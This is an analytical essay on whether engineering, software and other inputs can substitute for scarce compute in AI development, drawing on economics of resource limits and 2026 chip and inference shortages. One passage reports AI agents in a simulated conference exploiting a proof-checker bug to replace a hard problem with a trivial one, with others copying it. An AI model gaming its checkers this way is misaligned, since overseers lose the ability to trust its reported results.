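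K3.1 Pro is harder to interpret. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it is K3 with further post-training, so Moonshot reduced its lag at release from 95 to 64 days without a new pre-training run. This could be evidence that better post-training replaces pre-training compute, but distillation helps most in post-training, so it could also explain the gain.

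Chinese and American developers both publish methods that the other side can use. DeepSeek's V4 was trained with Muon, a rule for updating parameters that an American researcher introduced and Moonshot adapted to large models. DeepSeek has published its attention methods and much of its software. Chinese developers clearly contribute methods of their own, but American laboratories can also use their published efficiency methods and combine them with far more chips.

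### Catching up and leading

American companies with plenty of chips can also be well behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026, almost three times K3.1 Pro's lag. Lambert is surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, given how much more compute their developers had.

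This is good evidence that a company can stay close behind the leaders with much less compute, but weak evidence that the leaders could have advanced as fast with that amount. If a shortage hit every laboratory, there would be no better-funded competitor whose models the others could distil or whose experiments would show them what works. In this respect the controls differ from the oil shocks, which hit nearly all importing countries at once.

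The lags measure how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current score. As the pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this does not show how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current score. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot could take much longer than three months to close that gap if doing so requires a larger pre-training run.

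Chinese developers talk and act as though chip supply still constrains them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Lambert recounts in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that researchers at Moonshot were shocked when he joked during a visit that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s.

Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights was partly a way around this shortage, since other companies could then run K3 on their own chips. Moonshot also looked for capacity in Europe, mainly for running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

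Moonshot reportedly wants more Blackwell chips for its next model, K4, which it plans to make significantly larger (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack has surged to $2.8 million. Few buyers would pay that much if better engineering were a cheap replacement for more chips.

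## Hard floors: where no quantity of one input replaces another

A hard floor is a minimum quantity of one input below which no amount of the others gives the required result. A developer who cannot get more chips can usually manage with fewer, but other shortages may have no workaround. From the 1970s to the 1990s, economists argued about whether natural resources set hard floors for the whole economy. Their dispute shows what someone must establish to claim or deny that a floor exists in AI.

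### The dispute over essential resources

In 1972, a report called *The Limits to Growth* warned that dwindling resources and growing pollution could lead to collapse. Robert Solow, one of the economists behind the CES function, and Joseph Stiglitz responded with models of an economy that has only a finite stock of a resource such as oil. Couix (2019), in *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*, sets out their results. Solow used the Cobb-Douglas function

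Q = K^α · R^β · L^γ, where α + β + γ = 1.

Q is output, K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and L is labour. The resource is essential, because output is zero without it. But output per unit of the resource has no upper limit, so enough capital can make up for any cut that leaves some of the resource in use. Solow proved that a constant population can keep its consumption constant forever, using less of the resource each year, if and only if α is greater than β. Stiglitz added population growth and technical progress, and showed that consumption per person can stay constant if the population grows more slowly than λ/β, where λ is the yearly rate of progress. With progress of 1 percent a year and a β of 0.05, that limit is 20 percent a year.

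Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, writing in the same 1974 journal issue, examined what a planner would choose if future welfare counted for less than present welfare. In Stiglitz's version of this problem, consumption per person grows in the long run only if resource-saving progress is faster than the planner's discount rate. Without such progress, the planner lets consumption dwindle even where the economy could sustain it.

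These results depend on an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. If σ is above 1, production can continue without oil. If it is below 1, each barrel supports at most a fixed amount of output, so a finite stock eventually runs out and consumption falls to zero.

In *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), a volume of conference papers, Stiglitz explained that the σ that matters is its value as the resource approaches zero. That value may be lower than today's, or higher if scarcity pushes producers into a completely different technology. Stiglitz's evidence against a low σ was that the scarcest resources had not taken a sharply rising share of income over the previous century. Land once earned as much as half of national income and now earns far less, although there are many more people per acre. But progress that made land more productive could also have reduced land's share.

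In the same volume, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen called the Cobb-Douglas argument a "conjuring trick". Capital and labour transform materials, so they can reduce waste but cannot create the materials they work on. Making more capital also uses up resources. His former student Herman Daly later compared Solow's economy to a kitchen where a cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens.

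Couix points out that the objection about making capital fails, because capital in Solow's model comes from output that has already used the resource. Georgescu-Roegen therefore needed a limit on output per unit of resource, and looked for one in thermodynamics. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years and measured output by its value, not its weight. Drinks cans, for example, still need aluminium, but much less than they used to.

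Solow and Stiglitz's argument depends on output per unit of resource rising for as long as their forecasts ran. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly's argument depends on each unit of economic value requiring a minimum amount of material or energy, but physics sets such minimums only for particular objects and processes. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case.

AI developers have an advantage over Solow's economy because training does not use up text. But the distinction between the can and the aluminium still applies. A floor for one model or training method is not necessarily a floor for the capability people want from it.

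### Time that more chips cannot save

A model has to make its training updates one after another. Extra chips let a developer process more text per update, but beyond a certain batch size the additional text barely improves the update. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off as

(S/S_min − 1) · (D/D_min − 1) = 1.

S is the number of updates and D is the number of tokens processed to reach a given loss. S_min and D_min are their smallest possible values, and D_min/S_min is the critical batch size. Because compute is proportional to the tokens processed, the formula is an isoquant between time and compute.

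| Batch size relative to critical | Updates relative to minimum | Compute relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical batch size to ten times that size takes 5.5 times as much compute and reduces the number of updates by 45 percent. For a given model and training method, no amount of compute can bring the number of updates below a fixed minimum. This floor is less restrictive for the best models because the critical batch size grows as the loss falls.

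Each update also takes a minimum amount of time. Suppose a model has 93 layers, like Kimi K3, and its chips exchange results four times per layer in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, an update takes at least 7.4 milliseconds, however many chips share the work. A run of 33 trillion tokens with 60 million tokens per update needs 550,000 updates, which would take at least 68 minutes. Real training runs last weeks or months, far longer than this minimum.

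Moving data becomes a problem much sooner. When engineers split one large multiplication among 100 times as many chips, each chip does a hundredth of the arithmetic but still has to exchange about a tenth of the data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, warns that moving data can come to take up most of the time as models grow. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that chips in a three-month training run would start to lose a lot of time this way above about 10^28 operations, and that a three-month run of 10^31 operations would be impossible. The lower figure is about 500 times the compute that Kimi K3's training may have used.

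The 10^28 limit is not a hard floor, because a developer can exceed it by wasting more of each chip's time, although this is expensive. The 10^31 limit is a hard floor only under the calculation's assumptions, and larger batches, shallower models or longer runs would move it. Only the speed of light cannot be changed, and it means a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a 300-metre building.

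Reasoning has a similar limit, because a model generates each token from the ones before it. With the same 93 layers and only the forward exchanges, each token takes at least 3.7 milliseconds, so a 100,000-token chain of thought takes at least six minutes. More chips let a laboratory run more chains at once, but don't make a single chain finish sooner.

### Memory to hold a model

Even at one bit per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would take up 350 gigabytes, or nearly all the memory of two B200 chips.

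The weights do not all have to be in fast memory, however. An operator could keep them on ordinary drives and read the 104 billion active parameters for each token. At 4 bits each, these come to 52 gigabytes. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need over five seconds per token, so a 5,000-token answer would take about seven hours. Ordinary drives can therefore replace fast memory, but they make the model far slower. The operator still needs some kind of storage for the weights, though this floor applies only to that particular model.

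A smaller model with the same abilities would need less. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By their estimate, 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many parameters, and a model that can look facts up needs to store fewer of them. Nobody knows how many parameters a model needs to reason well with those facts, so there is no comparable estimate for its other abilities.

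### Energy per operation

Thermodynamics does set a minimum for computing. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A B200 uses about 1.1 × 10^−13 joules for a 4-bit operation, or nearly 40 million times as much. The real gap is smaller because an operation erases many bits. If it erases 100, the chip uses about 400,000 times the minimum.

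Ordinary transistors will reach other limits long before that. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as they were then, after allowing for the energy lost in switches and wires. If efficiency kept improving by about a third a year, as it has recently, that would take 18 years.

Landauer's limit sets a hard minimum on the energy needed to erase information, but a computer can reach the same answer while erasing less. In principle, a reversible computer could avoid most erasures, though it would probably be slow and need extra memory. A better algorithm can also reach the answer with fewer operations. The limit for conventional chips matters much more for planning a data centre, and it depends on today's kind of transistor.

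### Answers a model cannot find or recognise

Repeated sampling finds a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A language model gives almost every possible token some probability, so the chance of a correct answer is rarely exactly zero, but it can be too small to be useful. An answer with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt takes 10^15 operations, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance takes 10^21 operations, far less than training a large model. An answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance takes 10^27 operations, 50 times the compute that may have gone into training Kimi K3.

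A model's chance of getting a whole solution right falls quickly as the solution gets longer. If a solution depends on 100 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, the chance of getting them all right is less than one in 10^30. But the search becomes practical if a checker can test each choice as the model makes it, because each choice then takes two tries on average, or about 200 in total.

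Reinforcement learning also requires the model to be right sometimes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says this is why developers buy so many demonstrations from human experts. The demonstrations make success likely enough for reinforcement learning to work.

A model may also produce the right answer without anyone being able to pick it out. Suppose it gives the correct answer 20 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. If a developer has no checker and uses the most common answer, more attempts make the wrong choice more likely. No number of attempts can replace the new information needed here, which could come from a better-trained model or a person who knows the subject.

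Automatic checkers often test something narrower than what people want. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software. Checkers can be exploited even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents found a bug in the proof-checking system that let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some tried to report it.

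Genewein and colleagues think the lack of a reliable test of general ability above the human level could hinder further progress. Contests between AI systems could help, because they can have a clear winner even when no human could judge the play. It is unclear how to combine such contests into a test of general intelligence.

### Facts and feedback from the world

Compute cannot replace information that no text or model contains. If a laboratory's data would look the same whether or not a drug works, no amount of compute applied to those data can show whether it does. This is the clearest hard floor in AI, but it applies to specific facts, not to the total amount of text. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The minimum quantity of text in the Chinchilla formula therefore looks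 like a limit of current training methods rather than of learning in general.

In 2026, Reed and Tom Davidson disagreed about how much this floor would slow AI progress once AI systems can do AI research. Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in May that people and models get good at most things only through practice, and that AI companies lack the data for it. The internet has plenty of writing about running a company or winning a war but hardly any record of the steps involved. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself. If there are no relevant data, even an algorithm that learns a thousand times as efficiently can't make up for the lack.

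Reed does not expect simulations to fill the gap. A laboratory that has never seen a task done well cannot tell whether its simulation of the task is any good. Some information also does not exist until people act. Nobody knows which of two new products customers will prefer until both are on sale, and Reed doubts that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could predict this. Reed concludes that superintelligence outside programming will require slow and expensive deployment across the economy, and that a system improving itself in isolation would mostly get better at its own tests.

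Davidson replied to this kind of objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), arguing that learning algorithms transfer well between tasks even though trained models transfer poorly. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The Transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robots. Automated researchers could therefore develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs. They could then use it to learn the rest of the economy's work from about as much experience as a person needs.

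Davidson expects two delays during a software intelligence explosion. Today's models learned current methods from millions of human posts, tutorials and programs, and no such material will exist for methods that AI systems invent. Data quality will also become harder to improve once it exceeds what human experts can demonstrate, because AI systems will have to create better examples instead of collecting them. Davidson would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the explosion's length, but accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

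The claim that progress would still accelerate depends on the delay being proportional to the length of each round. Suppose successive rounds of improvement would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If missing data makes every round 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still half as long as the one before. But if every round also has to wait three months for results from the outside world, they take 15, 9 and 6 months, and no round can be shorter than three months.

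Davidson's assumption is plausible for AI research, because AI companies can watch their own systems do the work and run most of the experiments on computers. It is less plausible for research on drugs, materials or new chips. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions take a fixed time and that researchers cannot simulate new organisms accurately for long. In these fields, faster thinking shortens only part of each round of research.

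Reed's argument about missing data is strongest against the idea that an isolated data centre could become superhuman at everything. It is a weaker argument for a long delay after that, because a person starting a new job also has no data from that job and usually learns it within months. Davidson agrees that AI systems will need real-world data, but estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. He guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, though companies may refuse to share their data.

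Reed expects this to take much longer. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told the newsletter that there are too few experts to make good environments quickly. Both objections concern current methods, which Davidson expects automated researchers to replace. But Davidson concedes that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to, so the main step in Davidson's argument has little evidence yet.

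Davidson's 300 years of experience also include nothing that takes longer than four months. A thousand recordings could teach an AI system how managers decide on a new factory, but not how the factory performs five years later. Old records can supply some of these outcomes, but not those of a decision nobody has made before. Transformer reports that both sides mostly agree on this, and gives the example of a medicine to slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test.

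## How much substitution a continuing trend needs, and what the energy comparison shows

Most of the shortages that AI developers face slow an input's growth rather than stop it, and the other inputs have to make up the difference every year. Oil users had an easier task because cutting energy use per dollar of GDP by about 30 percent was enough to keep total American energy use flat until the price of oil collapsed in 1986 and the pressure eased. There is no similar relief while AI developers try to sustain a trend in which compute grows severalfold each year.

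### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year, and growth falls to twofold. To keep capability on its old path, other inputs have to make up a factor of 4.5/2, or 2.25, in the first year. This factor compounds annually, reaching about 11 after three years and 58 after five.

A 30 percent cut in energy per dollar stretches a given energy supply by a factor of 1.43. In AI, an equal saving would cover the gap for a little over five months. Larger one-off savings also run out quickly. If a laboratory could learn as much from half its experimental compute, it could use the other half to make its final training run 5.5 times as large, which would cover the gap for about two years.

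Software progress at its current rate cannot fill the gap, because the capability trend already includes it. Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year. To make up for the missing 2.25-fold annual growth in compute as well, software would have to improve 22.5-fold a year, or 6.75-fold if the true current rate is threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that means going 35 or 74 percent faster than now.

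Without any acceleration, progress would slow but continue. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If the score follows the logarithm of compute times software efficiency, the slowdown in compute growth to twofold a year would reduce this gain to about 11 points a year with tenfold annual software progress, and to a little under 10 with threefold.

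Those figures may be too high, since experiments also need chips and a general shortage could slow software progress. But METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before suggests that an acceleration of the required size is possible, although Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time.

### Where compute growth could slow

The latest estimate is that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, slightly above 4.5-fold, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. At the same rate of chip improvement, twofold growth would require training budgets to rise by about a third each year.

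Training compute has grown partly because leading training runs have become longer, and this may end soon. Epoch AI found that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects the lengthening to stop around May 2027 (90 percent interval August 2025 to September 2029), when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and methods. Unless developers compensated by using more chips at once, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

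The leading laboratories have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. Growth in world capacity has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach the same share in a little over three years.

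After that, the laboratories' computing power could grow only as fast as the total supply. To sustain fourfold annual growth, spending on chips and data centres would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, assuming chips keep improving at 49 percent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Large cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that investment at five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

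The table applies the same arithmetic to several slowdowns. The last two columns give the yearly software progress needed to stay on trend, depending on how fast software improves today.

| Compute growth before | Compute growth after | Extra factor needed each year | Total after three years | If software now improves 3× | If software now improves 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 2× | 2.25× | 11× | 6.75× | 22.5× |
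| 5× | 3.6× (runs stop getting longer) | 1.4× | 2.7× | 4.2× | 14× |
| 5× | 2.5× (runs grow with chip sales) | 2× | 8× | 6× | 20× |
| 5× | 1× (no growth) | 5× | 125× | 15× | 50× |

The second row looks manageable. The fourth would take software progress well beyond anything in the central estimates.

### Rebound

Savings do not always reduce the use of the scarce input. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power cheap enough for new purposes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens, considers the same argument for AI, that cheaper models bring in more users.

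Whether use of an input rises or falls depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose a new technique gets g times as much output from each unit of the input, and sellers pass the whole saving on. If ε is the price elasticity of demand for the output, as a positive number, use of the input is multiplied by

g^(ε − 1).

At ε = 0, doubling efficiency halves use of the input. At ε = 1, customers buy twice as much, so use of the input does not change. Above 1, use of the input rises, which economists call backfire.

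For energy, rebound usually removes only part of the saving. With Kudela and colleagues' long-run elasticity of 0.38 for electricity, doubling efficiency would reduce electricity use by 35 percent instead of 50. With Labandeira and colleagues' 0.65 for all energy, the reduction would be 22 percent. Both calculations probably exaggerate rebound, because some of the measured response to price comes from people buying efficient equipment rather than changing how much they heat their homes. They also leave out indirect effects: a household may spend the money it saves on a flight, and cheaper energy may help energy-intensive industries grow. A survey by Greening, Greene and Difiglio, which *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites, also covers these indirect effects.

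Demand for AI seems to respond more strongly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and from Microsoft's Azure. Their preliminary short-run elasticities are just above 1, and they infer "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects." They are right that backfire is limited, but at an elasticity of 1, efficiency gains free up no chips because new use absorbs the entire saving.

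Older figures for cloud computing vary more. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites one estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, a newer study with averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and another at about 0.5. Doubling efficiency would raise the use of computing by 15 percent at 1.2 and lower it by 29 percent at 0.5. None of these studies measured demand for AI computing specifically.

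Use of AI has grown as it has become cheaper. The cost of reaching a fixed capability has fallen very roughly five- to tenfold a year, while the number of tokens providers process has grown about tenfold. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be between 1 and 1.4. But models also improved and many people tried them for the first time, so some of the growth would have happened even if prices had stayed the same. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says only that the pattern is consistent with a rebound like the one Jevons described. It adds that each token can become cheaper to produce while the system as a whole stays congested.

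Rebound doesn't harm customers, who get more answers for their money, and a better training method still produces a better model. But serving the extra demand uses chips that the developer could otherwise use for training and research.

### The inference shortage of 2026

Epoch AI tried to measure that competition in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026). It started with the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and estimated how fast they could all run one large model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

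Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process the whole request in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time, and for each token they read the model's weights and a record of the earlier text from memory. Operators can overlap the stages by having the processors work on new requests during the memory reads for old ones. The total time is then either the time for all the arithmetic or the time for all the memory reads, whichever is longer.

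For requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving B users needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory reading. Memory reading takes longer up to about 870 users, and arithmetic takes longer above that. Epoch AI then allowed for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It also compared the predictions with 111 real test runs. The chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

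The length of the request makes an enormous difference:

| Tokens in each request | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Demand is harder to estimate. One estimate was that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. The chips could have handled that load with short and medium requests. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, often with long requests. The chips could supply only 500 million a second for requests that long.

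The growth rates are more worrying than the levels. Epoch AI expected capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year and found demand growing about tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.9-fold each year. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus of capacity would last only about two years.

The gap may be smaller. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reports that Google's monthly tokens rose from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion in a year, or about sevenfold, after an almost 50-fold rise the year before. Supply for long tasks has also grown faster than expected. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. If demand grows sevenfold a year and capacity for agents grows 4.6-fold, demand gains on supply by only about 1.5-fold a year.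 Token counts also mix small models with large ones, so nobody knows how fast demand for a model of fixed size is growing.

By the spring, however, there were signs of an actual shortage. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Some of the new demand comes from the laboratories themselves. By October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

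Flexible demand makes such a shortage less disruptive than an oil shock. With an elasticity of 1, a 4 percent shortfall raises the price by about 4 percent, whereas the price of oil doubled during a shortfall of that size in 1979. Epoch AI expects users with routine tasks to move to smaller models, which improve quickly. It expects the largest models to become more expensive and go to the users who gain most from them, such as programmers. This is also substitution, although it rations access to the best models instead of expanding it.

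### One shortage after another

A developer who secures enough electricity still needs chips, and every AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers.

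AI companies use 12 percent of advanced wafers, so they could in principle increase their use about eightfold by outbidding makers of phones and computers. For an input of which they already use 90 percent, they could gain at most another 11 percent this way, and any further growth would require new capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips, expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Sales of high-bandwidth memory roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but supply still fell short of demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production by late 2025.

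Ordinary computers also became more expensive to build. Alderson, a technology blogger, shows that the price of one type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

Adding more chips then makes electricity the problem again. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year. If capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, power use still has to grow almost 1.9-fold, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

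The value of saving on one input depends on how close the next limit is. Suppose a new method doubles what a developer gets from each processor, but memory allows only 30 percent more output. Output then rises by 30 percent, and the developer can't use the rest of the improvement without more memory. Estimates that treat one input as scarce and all others as plentiful leave out the second limit.

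### Energy and AI compared

The most obvious difference between energy and computing is their share of costs, which is about 5 percent for energy and 54 to 62 percent for computing at the AI companies for which Epoch AI found figures. At σ = 0.5, halving the supply of an input reduces output by about 5 percent if its share is 5 percent, and by 38 percent if its share is 60 percent. A large share also gives companies a strong reason to economise, since using a tenth less compute saves 6 percent of the budget. But savings take time to find, while output falls immediately. On balance, the larger share makes the energy comparison less favourable to AI.

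AI has the advantage that its stock of chips turns over much faster than the stocks of cars and furnaces did, at least while the supply of new chips keeps growing. Individual chips stay useful for longer than that turnover suggests. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

It is harder to say whether AI or energy use has more room left for efficiency gains. American carmakers raised the fuel economy of new cars about 1.7-fold in ten years, while most estimates put the gain in AI training efficiency above that in a single year. But one of the simplest savings in AI, using lower-precision numbers, is nearly exhausted. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for algorithms. The record so far favours AI, but much of it dates from years when compute was growing rapidly.

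Before the 1973 shock, however, energy users had less incentive to economize than AI companies have now. Energy was cheap, and many possible savings had gone unexplored. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technology improved about 16 times as fast afterwards. AI companies already spend heavily on making better use of compute, so they would have fewer neglected ideas to turn to in a shortage. They would need a much smaller acceleration, 35 to 74 percent in the main example, but it would have to come from researchers who are already trying hard. Methods that work best in small training runs may be an exception, if developers have passed them over while compute was growing.

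AI developers are also short of several inputs at once. When oil became expensive, power companies could burn coal or build nuclear plants, and the materials for both were available. AI developers can reduce computation by using a sparser model, but that requires more memory, which was already scarce in 2026. They can also train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, but that requires more text.
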